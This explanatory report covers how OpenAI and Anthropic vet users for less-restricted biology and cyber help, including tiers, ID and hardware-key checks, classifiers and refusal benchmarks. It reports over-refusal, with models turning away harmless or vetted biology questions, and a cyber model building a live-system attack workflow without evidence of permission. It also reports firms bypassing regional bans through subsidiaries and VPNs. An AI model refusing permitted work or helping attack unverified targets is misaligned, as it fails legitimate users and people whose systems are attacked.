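Independent scientists have few ways to get access. OpenAI requires applicants to Trusted Access for Biology Research to belong to an organization and have a research purpose consistent with its mission. A retired virologist who works alone may be better qualified than most people at an approved company, but she has no affiliation to verify. She could register a company, but she would then be responsible for detecting her own misuse.

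Anthropic also separates cheaper access from less restricted access. Its discounted team plan requires a principal investigator (the scientist who leads a research group) or someone in an equivalent role at an academic or nonprofit institution. Any researcher can apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project, but Anthropic said in the same announcement that biologists and chemists would still be limited to Opus-class models.

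Start-ups can get access more easily than they could in 2025. Anthropic's original exemptions required an established relationship and a history of compliance, which new companies lack. OpenAI's Special Access Program required a service agreement. A start-up can now apply through OpenAI's public form, and if it works on biodefense, OpenAI may sponsor its access to GPT-Rosalind.

The contract may still be a problem for small companies. A company with five employees will struggle to separate duties as OpenAI suggests. It must also compensate OpenAI for third-party claims that arise from use of the company's credentials in violation of the terms, and the clause sets no limit on the amount. A start-up might not survive a claim that a large drug company can insure against. The clause exempts government bodies that the law prohibits from agreeing to it, but not small companies.

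Whether a laboratory in a poorer country gets access depends largely on what OpenAI accepts as evidence of good governance. Rosalind Biodefense is open to qualified applicants globally, and the terms of Trusted Access for Biology Research do not require a certificate from any particular government. But a well-run laboratory may lack a formal insider-risk program or be in a country with no national body to certify its biosafety. Wybitul warned of this unfairness when he proposed tying access to certificates. Partnering with an approved university might help, provided the university's application covers the joint work.

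Foreign governments have more limited access because OpenAI's expansion for public institutions covers US and allied partners. Anthropic developed its program with the US government and did not say in its August announcement whether scientists outside the US would qualify. Some of the laboratories closest to an outbreak could therefore have the hardest time getting detailed help with the pathogen that caused it.

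### BioTIER's proposal for what to unlock

These programs are vague about which answers approval unlocks. "Dual-use areas" could include anything from a standard method for counting virus particles to advice on making a virus spread more easily. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, a July paper from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, proposed clearer boundaries. They sorted biology questions into three sets by the harm the answers could do:

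| Set | Examples | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | Obtaining live high-risk pathogens, evading DNA-synthesis screening | Refuse to everyone, apart from researchers who test the restrictions |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | Detailed virus-engineering methods, measuring pathogen quantities | Open to verified scientists under institutional oversight |
| Related Biology | Harmless biology, including general information about risky topics | Open to everyone |

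Marshall and colleagues would also remove the Catastrophe Avoidance material from the data used to train models. This would protect against a mistaken approval or a stolen account, because even users with full access could not get knowledge the model had never learned. They would let developers keep restrictions on certain government-regulated pathogens and toxins, known in the United States as select agents, even for verified scientists.

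The proposal is close to what OpenAI already does for approved institutions, which get more detail on dual-use questions but no help with weapons. It mainly adds a written taxonomy that developers could share. A biosafety committee could then see what kind of access it would be supervising, and an approval would mean roughly the same thing at each company.

To find out which biology questions models now refuse, 15 experts wrote 542 questions, and the researchers asked 52 models each question ten times. They counted a refusal as correct for the 398 questions in the two restricted sets and an answer as correct for the 144 in the open set. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the restricted questions, more than any other model, but answered only 76.3% of the open ones. Its mistakes on the open questions were concentrated in topics close to the boundary between open and restricted.

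Of the 398 restricted questions, 149 belong to the set that Marshall and colleagues would open to verified researchers. A model that refuses all 149 gets a perfect score on that set, even though it would turn away a vaccine developer who had no way to get verified. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model handles anonymous users, and a separate test with approved accounts would be needed to show whether trusted access works.

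A model can be more cautious with anonymous users without making more mistakes on harmless questions. Between May and July 2026, the share of restricted questions that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its answers to the open questions changed little. Over the same period, the share that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused fell from 67.2% to 52.3%. A laboratory that applied for special access in May might have found by July that the ordinary model answered more of its questions than before.

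Marshall and colleagues acknowledged that their middle set would be hard to administer. Institutions supervise research to different standards, intent is difficult to verify, and credential sharing and spoofing would weaken the checks. They wrote that neighboring fields had systems for verifying people by institutional affiliation, but that nobody had systematically deployed them for AI biosecurity.

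A more basic objection is that attackers can use another model. DeepSeek-V3.1, which anyone can download, answered 379 of the 398 restricted questions. The researchers did not grade whether the answers were accurate or useful enough to help an attacker, and they note that downloadable models are still less capable than the best closed ones. Strict vetting therefore makes the most sense for models such as Mythos and GPT-Rosalind, if they can give help that an attacker could not get elsewhere. For questions that a freely available model answers just as well, vetting takes up scientists' time and provides little protection.

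## How does OpenAI decide who gets less restricted cyber help?

OpenAI's cybersecurity program, now called Daybreak, works on the same principle as its biology programs but is also open to individuals. A self-employed security researcher can join the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, by passing an ID check, paying for a ChatGPT plan and buying a hardware security key. The upper tier, Daybreak Red, is for organizations and includes models that OpenAI trained specifically to find and exploit software flaws.

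### From a plan to a pilot

On 10 December 2025, in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, OpenAI promised customers working on cyber defense "tiered access" to its models' enhanced capabilities. It had not yet decided which capabilities to restrict. Its models were quickly getting better at capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system. GPT-5 had scored 27% in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI therefore started planning as if every new model could reach "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can develop working attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or meaningfully help with stealthy intrusions into companies and industrial plants.

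The pilot, Trusted Access for Cyber, began on 5 February 2026 with the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI said in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that it wanted to make dual-use requests such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" easier for honest users while preventing malicious activity.

Individuals could join by verifying their identity on the ChatGPT website. According to *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), this meant photographing a government ID for Persona, the company that also handles OpenAI's organization verification. Businesses could ask their OpenAI representative for access for a whole team. Researchers who needed an even more permissive model could express interest in an invite-only program.

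### What happens without approval

OpenAI trains its models to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as help with stealing passwords. It also runs classifiers that look for suspicious activity in customers' traffic. During the pilot, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Cyber Safety*, the system rerouted high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cyber work. API logs showed which model had responded, but at first only a test version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, displayed a notice of the switch.

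Rerouting is milder than a refusal because the customer still gets an answer. But a programmer who doesn't notice the switch may waste time trying to work out why the model got worse at the task.

The first version of this safeguard applied mainly to whole accounts. Affected customers could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining Trusted Access, including those whose ordinary programming the classifier had mistaken for an attack. OpenAI planned to switch to checking individual requests in most cases. It expected the safeguards to affect only a very small portion of traffic and wanted very few users to need the program.

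OpenAI can also block an answer or refer a case for enforcement, which combines automated and human review. According to a November 2026 copy of its troubleshooting page, a customer may see a notice that a fallback model has taken over, an API error called `cyber_policy`, or an ordinary refusal from the model. Approved customers can still see all of these, though less often.

### More tiers and more permissive models

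On 14 April 2026, OpenAI added tiers for people willing to prove both their identity and that they worked in cyber defense. Customers in the highest tiers could request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had trained to refuse less. It could also help with binary reverse engineering, or working out what a compiled program does without its source code. Analysts often need this when they examine malware. OpenAI started with a limited group of vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers.

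OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that risk depends on who is using a model as well as what the model can do. The company wanted objective criteria, such as identity checks, that it could apply more automatically over time. It did not think it practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It also warned of limits on access where it could see less of how a model was used, especially under zero data retention or through another company's platform.

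Willison found the April announcement hard to follow. The arrangement was clearer by May, when OpenAI described three levels of access for its next model. Ordinary GPT-5.5 was for everyday work such as secure code review and patching. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access was for verified defenders who analyzed malware or confirmed that a reported flaw was real. GPT-5.5-Cyber was for authorized offensive testing, including penetration testing, in which a hired team attacks a customer's systems to find weaknesses. This third level had stronger verification and account controls.

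At first, only defenders responsible for critical infrastructure could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, the model in OpenAI's top access tier. OpenAI had trained this first version mainly to refuse fewer security requests, so it did not expect the model to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

### One task at three levels of access

OpenAI's May announcement, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, illustrates the levels with two requests. The first asks for a proof of concept, with written instructions, for a publicly documented flaw in web software. A proof of concept is a small program that shows an attack works. Defenders use them to check that a patch has fixed the flaw, and attackers can adapt them.

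A user without approval who asks GPT-5.5 for this may get a notice that the system has flagged the chat, with an invitation to apply for Trusted Access. If the model answers, it declines to write the attack and offers safer help, such as a tool that checks whether the customer is running an affected version. With Trusted Access, the same model writes the proof of concept and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, and offers to add a patched version for comparison.

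The second request is to try the attack on a live system at a given address. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declines and offers to plan a check that involves no attack and covers only systems the customer's organization owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber builds a workflow for attacking the live system and reports that the workflow succeeded in a test on a local server.

The second request does not identify the live system's owner or indicate whether the owner agreed to the test. In the published exchange, GPT-5.5-Cyber has no more evidence of permission than GPT-5.5 does, but it helps because OpenAI has vetted the customer and the customer has promised to test only systems it is allowed to test. If the customer breaks that promise, monitoring has to catch it.

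OpenAI said that approval reduced classifier refusals but that its safeguards would still block malicious activity, including credential theft, evading detection, maintaining access to someone else's system, deploying malware and exploiting third-party systems. Authorized penetration tests also involve some of these activities, so the model or a classifier sometimes has to determine whether a request is part of a legitimate test.

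### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

OpenAI launched Daybreak in June 2026, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Daybreak combined Trusted Access for Cyber and GPT-5.5-Cyber with other security products, including an agent that searches code for flaws. CyberMaterial reported that an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber was initially available to only about 30 partner companies.

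OpenAI introduced the two current tiers, Blue and Red, on 10 August. Blue gave approved defenders OpenAI's general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work. Red gave them specialized models, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber.

Blue and Red deal with different causes of refusal. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that Blue removed the system-level guardrails that screened cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's general-purpose model. But Sol could still refuse a request because of its training. To reduce those refusals, OpenAI trained a separate model and offered it through Red.

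The company measured the difference with an internal test made up of requests for advanced work, such as combining several flaws into one attack or getting around a login check. It counted how often each model completed the request:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
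| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference on this test because Sol itself would refuse the requests. Most of them were also the kind of work OpenAI intends for Red, so the result does not show that Blue is useless for examining malware or checking a patch. OpenAI gave no comparable figure for those tasks.

The jump from 57.3% to 95.0% shows that the same tier came to unlock much more help. One of OpenAI's sample requests is for a tool that bypasses an operating system's protection for stored browser data. GPT-5.5-Cyber refuses, while GPT-5.6-Cyber starts to explain a method. An authorized tester may need such a tool to show what a thief could take.

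GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol at turning known flaws into working attacks. It did worse on a test that included writing vulnerability reports, and OpenAI attributed the weaker result to its shorter, less detailed reports. OpenAI rated both models High.

OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published on 5 November, introduced a specialized model for finding exploitable vulnerabilities and developing fixes. OpenAI gave it a higher risk rating, "Critical", which is the top level in its framework. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, the company said the model outperformed its general-purpose base model, GPT-6 Astra, on most cyber tasks, even when Astra did not refuse. Mistakenly approving an attacker could now give them a model that is more capable as well as less likely to refuse.

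OpenAI therefore released GPT-6 Cyber to select Red customers first. The same day, it opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber to all approved Red customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that the company planned to give all of them GPT-6 Cyber over the following weeks.

OpenAI also added safeguards that do not depend on the initial vetting. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* lists monitoring of cyber tasks, checks on whether the model's behavior matches what the user has permission to do, and limits on requests that could severely harm critical infrastructure. The permission check is relevant to the May example, where the request gave no evidence of permission. In OpenAI's tests without deployment safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber exceeded its limits in 0.07% of the graded runs and GPT-5.6 Cyber in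 5.51%. These figures do not measure how well the safeguards catch a customer who lies about having permission.

### Which models each tier covers

By late November 2026, Blue no longer unlocked OpenAI's newest general-purpose models. This table follows OpenAI's overview in a copy from 30 November:

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
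| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, except for users in a Red-approved organization | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Existing approved customers only |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after separate approval |

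An independent researcher with Blue therefore gets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on any model numbered 6.1 or higher. She can use the newer general-purpose models if her plan includes them, but with the same safeguards as any other customer.

OpenAI probably restricts Astra because of its abilities. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber reached only the High threshold. Astra reached the Critical threshold, and OpenAI did not give all users equal access to its cyber capabilities when it came out in September, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). A general-purpose model with reduced refusals can be riskier than an older specialized one.

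On 21 November, OpenAI said it was still working to bring reduced refusals on Astra to Blue customers. By the end of the month, it had done so only for Blue users whose organization also had Red approval. This helps a large security company that wants to give some employees the lower tier, but not someone working alone.

### How an individual gets in

Individuals can apply only for Blue. In August, OpenAI said both tiers were available to approved individuals and organizations, but its November pages restrict Red applications to organizations. A few individuals may have access to Red as an exception.

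Applicants must be at least 18 and have an eligible paid plan. OpenAI puts account security before the identity check:

1. The applicant opens the Daybreak page on the ChatGPT website and starts the setup.
2. She turns on Advanced Account Security and registers two secure ways to sign in, at least one of them a compatible physical key.
3. She saves her recovery keys and signs in again, because enrollment signs her out of every device.
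4. She verifies her identity.
5. She chooses which hardware key to use for Daybreak.
6. She checks whether OpenAI has approved her, since completing the other steps does not guarantee it.

The physical security key must meet FIDO2, a standard for signing in without a password. It stores a secret that attackers can't copy to another device, so they generally need the key itself. During registration, the key must also provide signed information about its model, which OpenAI checks. OpenAI currently rejects two models from the manufacturer TrustKey. Passkeys saved on a phone or in a password manager do not qualify.

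Advanced Account Security also turns off passwords, sign-in codes sent by email or text message, and ordinary email recovery. Otherwise, an attacker could bypass the hardware key by taking over the applicant's email account. However, an honest user can lock herself out. If she loses her sign-in methods but has a recovery key, she must wait 48 hours to finish recovering the account. If she loses the recovery keys too, she may lose the account permanently.

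OpenAI can withdraw access after approval if a user turns off Advanced Account Security or removes her last qualifying key. She then has to verify her identity again to reapply. OpenAI has also withdrawn access from some Blue users because of an error in its own verification process and asked them to reapply.

Daybreak is not available in every region, so some applicants cannot get approval regardless of their documents. OpenAI does not list the excluded regions on its troubleshooting page. As with organization verification, support staff cannot override a failed check.

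### The security deadlines

OpenAI tightened the account rules in stages over 2026, and the dates overlap:

- In May, it said individuals using its most capable and permissive cyber models would need Advanced Account Security from 1 June.
- On 10 August, it announced that all individual Daybreak accounts would need hardware keys from 1 September.
- By November, its help pages gave existing individual users until 1 October to meet the full requirements or lose access.

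The June rule covered only people using the most permissive models. By September, OpenAI wanted a physical key from every program member, including those using only general-purpose models with reduced refusals. The October date seems to give existing members an extra month, although OpenAI does not explain the change. OpenAI may have applied the September rule to new applicants while existing members ordered keys.

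In May, OpenAI let organizations instead attest that their single sign-on system, which gives employees one company account for many services, was resistant to phishing. Employees with access through their company therefore did not need to follow the individual procedure. However, someone who has applied as an individual is not exempt just because they belong to a ChatGPT Business workspace.

### How an organization gets in

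A company applies through its API account or its ChatGPT workspace, and one application covers both. Any user can start the application, but an administrator must approve and submit it. Governments have a separate form.

Persona then emails the company's contact to carry out a "Know Your Business" check. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* does not list the documents Persona requests. OpenAI then checks eligibility itself and decides whether to approve Blue, Red or both. This follows the same pattern as OpenAI's organization verification, but the applicant may also have to describe its security expertise and planned work.

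Approved users must follow OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy and work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They cannot resell access or build it into a product for customers. A separate partner program lets companies such as CrowdStrike and PwC use the models on clients' systems. The clients do not get access to the models, according to Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* (2026). A signed contract does not guarantee Daybreak access.

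Every Daybreak control is still off after OpenAI approves an organization. For the API, an organization owner must turn on the approved tier for a particular project, which is a subdivision of the account with its own API keys. The owner cannot use the default project, and someone who manages only the project cannot change the setting. For ChatGPT and Codex, a workspace owner grants access to particular roles. Codex users who sign in through ChatGPT must also turn on a Daybreak switch before sending a request.

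These settings let a company give Daybreak to its security team without giving it to a customer-service chatbot in another project. They also limit the damage from a mistaken approval if the company configures them carefully, but OpenAI still relies on an administrator to keep the wrong people and products out.

Red organizations must enforce single sign-on wherever they use the tier. GPT-6 Cyber needs its own approval, and by default its API requests must come from approved network addresses. Someone who stole the API key would therefore also need to send requests from the company's network. OpenAI does not mention such a default for the other models, so a leaked key from a Daybreak project may be more useful to an attacker with those models.

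### What a single API request declares

A customer can have the right approval and still get the standard refusals. The request needs an API key from an enabled project, a model the organization may use, and the right value for a setting called `access_programs.cyber`. The possible values are:

- `daybreak_blue`, for reduced refusals on general-purpose models that support Blue;
- `daybreak_red`, for the specialized cyber models;
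- `standard`, for the ordinary safeguards.

For example, a developer investigating malware with GPT-6 Sol would use a key from the company's Daybreak project, enter `gpt-6-sol` as the model and set the access program to `daybreak_blue`. OpenAI says to use the Blue value for this model even if the organization has Red access. For GPT-5.6 Cyber, the developer would enter `gpt-5.6-cyber` and `daybreak_red`. The developer has to name the cyber model because choosing Red does not switch the request to one, and also needs permission to use it.

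Separating the model from the access program lets an approved team keep standard safeguards for most of its work. An agent that writes billing software, for instance, doesn't need reduced refusals, and an attacker who took control of it could misuse them.

If a developer left the setting out, earlier models used the highest Daybreak tier available to the customer. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, a request without the setting gets standard safeguards. This makes developers less likely to use reduced refusals by accident, but approved customers may see more unexpected refusals until they update their software. OpenAI supports Terra's reduced refusals only through its newer Responses API, so a developer who uses the older Chat Completions interface gets standard safeguards even with Red approval.

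Because so many settings can cause a refusal, OpenAI suggests that organizations test their setup. Its onboarding guide reuses the first request from the May example, the proof of concept for a known flaw, as an authorized test on a local system. A refusal may mean that a setting is wrong or that the request triggered a safeguard that still applies after approval.

### How OpenAI chooses, and how many it has approved

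OpenAI says it considers identity and trust verification, risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Only identity comes close to the objective, automated test it described in April. Someone has to judge how much an applicant would help the wider field, and OpenAI does not say how much weight it gives that judgment. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used software project might have a strong case but would have to guess what evidence to provide.

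OpenAI is also backing a $1 billion program that subsidizes access for government agencies and essential-service providers with limited resources. This should help public hospitals or water companies that could pass the checks but couldn't afford to use the models enough.

The published figures are too vague to show whether participation has grown rapidly or barely at all. In April, OpenAI said it was scaling Trusted Access to "thousands" of individual defenders and "hundreds" of teams, which described an expansion under way, not the number approved. In November, it said "thousands" of security professionals took part in Daybreak, according to The Vanguard USA. Neither statement gives separate figures for Blue and Red.

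Some security researchers told TechCrunch, as The Vanguard USA reported, that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use downloadable models with the safeguards removed. The November model table partly supports this, because an individual who passes every check still gets standard safeguards on OpenAI's newest models. Whether this leaves researchers worse off than attackers depends on how well the downloadable models perform compared with GPT-6 Sol, the newest Sol model on which individuals can get reduced refusals.

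## How does Anthropic verify users and grant cyber access?

Anthropic has three measures that determine who can use Claude and for what. An ownership rule from September 2025 excludes companies controlled from places where Anthropic doesn't offer its models, such as China and Russia. ID checks, which began in April 2026, require some account holders to show a government document and take a selfie. The Cyber Verification Program gives approved security professionals fewer refusals, as OpenAI's Daybreak does. Satisfying one measure doesn't help with the others. For example, a penetration tester with an accepted ID still can't use Claude for an employer registered in Moscow, even if she works from Berlin.

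News reports sometimes confuse these measures with each other or with changes to Anthropic's general rules. On 11 November 2026, Russian outlets reported that Anthropic would cut off employees of Russian companies the next day, including those working abroad. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) explained that the exclusion was already in force. The date came from Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), which mostly clarified existing rules. The list of supported countries had not changed since May.

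### Who controls the customer

Anthropic's terms already prohibited use from unsupported regions, but Chinese companies kept getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, published on 4 September 2025, extended the ban to organizations controlled by owners in those regions, wherever the organizations operate. Anthropic argued that the law in countries like China can force a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever its staff would prefer. It also worried that such companies would use Claude for distillation.

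The rule covers any company in which businesses headquartered in unsupported regions own more than 50%, directly or indirectly. Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify how to calculate indirect ownership. Suppose a Beijing company owns 80% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software firm in Dublin. Multiplying the stakes gives the Beijing company 48% of the Dublin firm, which is below the limit. But the Beijing company controls the holding company, which controls the Dublin firm. The announcement presents majority ownership as one example of control, so the Dublin firm is probably excluded.

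By November 2026, according to Meduza, the rules excluded companies in which people or organizations "from unsupported regions" held a controlling stake. The effect on founders who have emigrated depends on whether "from" refers to residence or nationality. A Russian citizen living in Portugal can own a Portuguese company that uses Claude only if it refers to residence.

The announcement also doesn't explain how Anthropic finds out who owns a customer. Anthropic's instructions for verifying a business ask for a legal name, an address and a registration number, but not a list of owners. Anthropic can use the registration number to look the company up, although a registry may show only the immediate shareholder. Federal ownership reports might have helped, but they no longer cover American companies. Anthropic could also ask the customer directly. Its *K12 terms*, the contract for schools,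 require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, and a similar clause would let it ask a company about its shareholders.

The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem* describes reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, contained hidden code that could flag users based in China or linked to a Chinese laboratory. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic called it a March experiment against account abuse and distillation, and said stronger safeguards had since replaced it. Such flags can prompt an investigation, but they don't show who owns a company.

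Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, an AFP report, cites an executive's estimate that the exclusion would affect revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". In July 2026, Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* described companies, allegedly including ByteDance, still using overseas subsidiaries, cloud services and VPNs to reach Claude. Anthropic responded that it was expanding its detection systems and closing accounts that broke the rule.

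### What triggers an ID check

Most Claude users never see the identity check. An Anthropic spokesperson said it applied to "a small number of cases" where activity suggested fraud or abuse, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. Anthropic's help page, *Identity verification on Claude*, in a copy from 30 August 2026, lists broader grounds. Users may have to verify their identity when they access certain capabilities, during routine integrity checks, or for other safety and compliance reasons. Because a routine check doesn't require suspicion, a request for ID doesn't prove that Anthropic thinks someone has broken a rule.

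Anthropic uses identity checks partly to enforce its regional rules. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reported in November that access from an unsupported area or unauthorized resale of Claude could lead to a check. Resale can let people in unsupported countries use an account opened by someone in a supported one.

Anthropic verifies users through Persona, which also checks IDs for OpenAI. An individual shows a physical, government-issued photo ID, such as a passport, driver's license or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie with a phone. Persona does not accept scans, digital IDs or student cards. Someone verifying for an organization needs the same documents and the company's details. Anthropic had added this business verification to its help page by early August.

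### Does the passport's nationality matter?

Some users believe Anthropic closed their accounts because of their nationality. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reported in October that Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, had lost access after verifying their identities. Anthropic had not confirmed that nationality was the reason.

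According to Meduza's summary, the rules exclude people who are in an unsupported region, but not citizens of those countries who live elsewhere. EconoTimes reported mixed outcomes for users who showed Chinese passports. One passed a check on 31 October, faced a second on 12 November and then lost the account, while others kept using Claude. An automatic ban on Chinese citizens is therefore unlikely, but Anthropic could still treat a passport as one sign of a connection to an unsupported country.

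The bans could have other explanations. An older version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists "account creation from an unsupported location" among the reasons for a ban after verification. That rule might apply to someone who opened an account in Moscow and later moved to Auckland, or to someone who works remotely for a Russian company. These users would know only that they had submitted a Russian passport and then lost the account.

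### Who holds the documents, and who hears appeals

Persona collects and holds the ID images and selfies. Anthropic sets the rules for their use and retention, and its staff can view the records on Persona's platform when necessary, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic says it doesn't copy or store the images itself and doesn't use identity data to train models. It may have to disclose the data in response to a valid legal demand.

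The August version of the help page is less specific about these arrangements than the older one. The older version said that verification data stayed between the user, Persona and Anthropic. The August version refers to "fraud prevention partners", which could include other contractors. The older version also said that Persona had to delete data within limits set by Anthropic and the law. The August version drops that sentence and refers readers to the privacy policy. Neither version states how many days the images are kept.

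Anthropic's July 2026 privacy policy lists facial geometry templates among the data the company may collect, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. A template is a set of measurements that software uses to compare faces. Gadget Review notes that an Illinois law treats such templates as biometric information, which brings extra legal duties. The policy may describe the existing check more fully rather than add a new one, since matching a selfie to a passport photo generally involves measuring both faces. It also doesn't contradict Anthropic's statement about images, because a company can hold a template without holding the photo.

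If a check fails because of a blurry photo or an expired document, the user can retry several times and then contact Anthropic through a help form. OpenAI's process is less forgiving because nobody can override a result. Users with banned accounts can appeal separately to Anthropic's Safeguards team. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* predicted that Anthropic would struggle to defend the fairness of appeals across so many users. EconoTimes described users who couldn't change the type of document they had selected, and support pages that kept redirecting them. Anthropic had published no totals for checks or account closures by 12 November, so the frequency of such problems is unknown.

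### Which checks reach API customers

The regional and ownership rules apply to every way of accessing Claude. Anthropic's *Commercial terms* require business customers to follow its Supported Regions Policy. *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России*, an article in the Russian business newspaper Kommersant, lists the API, cloud platforms and resellers among the services covered.

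It is less clear when API customers face ID checks. Most public complaints come from subscribers to the chatbot and Claude Code, but Anthropic's help page doesn't exempt API accounts, and the business verification it describes is clearly meant for organizations. The page doesn't make verification a general condition of using the API, whereas OpenAI required it of some customers who wanted o3. API customers are certain to face the check when they apply for restricted cyber help.

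| Measure | API customers | Consumer accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Regional and ownership rules | Apply to all | Apply to all |
| Identity or business verification | Possible, and required for the cyber program | In selected cases, and required for the cyber program |
| Age check | Apparently not | When Anthropic needs to confirm a user's age |

Anthropic's age check is separate from its identity check. According to its *Age assurance on Claude*, the company receives only a pass or fail result and never sees the user's ID or image. It therefore can't use the age check to recognize someone it has already banned.

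### Project Glasswing

Anthropic at first withheld its Mythos models from the public. In April 2026, it launched Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview only to organizations it had selected. In June, it extended the project to about 150 new organizations in more than fifteen countries.

Glasswing restricted access to the whole model, so outsiders couldn't use Mythos Preview even for harmless tasks such as editing a spreadsheet. Anthropic therefore didn't need a classifier to separate outsiders' safe requests from their dangerous ones. Instead, it had to choose the participants carefully.

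Glasswing's members have since joined the Cyber Verification Program. An October copy of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says they will move to the program's highest tier without needing new approval for the models they already use. Their existing access continues under the old terms.

### The cyber program in mid-2026

While Glasswing restricted Mythos, Anthropic sold its Opus and Sonnet models to everyone and used classifiers to block dangerous cyber requests. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, in a copy from 17 July 2026, divides the blocked work into two categories:

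- **Prohibited use** is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware or stealing data on a large scale.
- **High-risk dual use** also has legitimate defensive purposes, such as exploiting a vulnerability or developing tools for offensive testing.

Customers could apply to have the blocks on high-risk dual-use work lifted, but the blocks on prohibited work stayed in place even after approval. The program was free and had only one level of access, and Anthropic aimed to answer applications within two business days. Anthropic warned that it would sometimes reject eligible applicants by mistake and block legitimate work by approved ones, and it offered an appeal form for both.

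When Anthropic had a single level of cyber access, a hospital analyst who wanted to examine malware applied for the same approval as a firm that built attack tools for clients. Strict vetting would have burdened the analyst needlessly, but light vetting would have given the same permissions to someone posing as the firm.

### Three tiers since October

Anthropic replaced the single level with three tiers in October 2026. The table follows a copy of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* from 2 December:

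| Tier | Work it unlocks | Who may apply | Default limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Individuals and organizations on paid plans | None, but individual approval covers one person |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, developing exploits and offensive tools | Organizations with Enterprise or API accounts | 75 |
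| Specialized Access | Authorized testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organizations with Enterprise or API accounts | 25 |

Every tier includes the newest Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. This is a large change from Glasswing and from the July program, which covered only Opus and Sonnet. An independent researcher who passes the Defense checks can now use Mythos 5.2 on an ordinary paid plan, although subscribers to Pro, the basic plan, have to buy usage credits for it. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue does not reduce refusals for individuals on OpenAI's newest models.

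But Defense Access covers a narrower range of work than the July program. In July, approval could unlock activities including vulnerability exploitation and offensive tool development. Exploit and tool development now fall under Red Team Access, which individuals can't apply for. A bug bounty hunter (someone companies pay for reporting flaws) can use Claude to confirm a flaw but may still be blocked when trying to build a full attack. Customers who joined before October keep their earlier access to the older models.

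Anthropic forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. Approval doesn't loosen safeguards outside cybersecurity, so a researcher who needs detailed biology answers has to use Anthropic's separate program for life scientists.

### What applicants have to prove

For Defense Access, applicants verify their identity, describe their security work and accept the program's terms. Organizations also go through business verification and attest that they have certain security controls. Anthropic aims to decide within two days, which is enough time to check documents and read a short description, but probably not to investigate whether the description is true.

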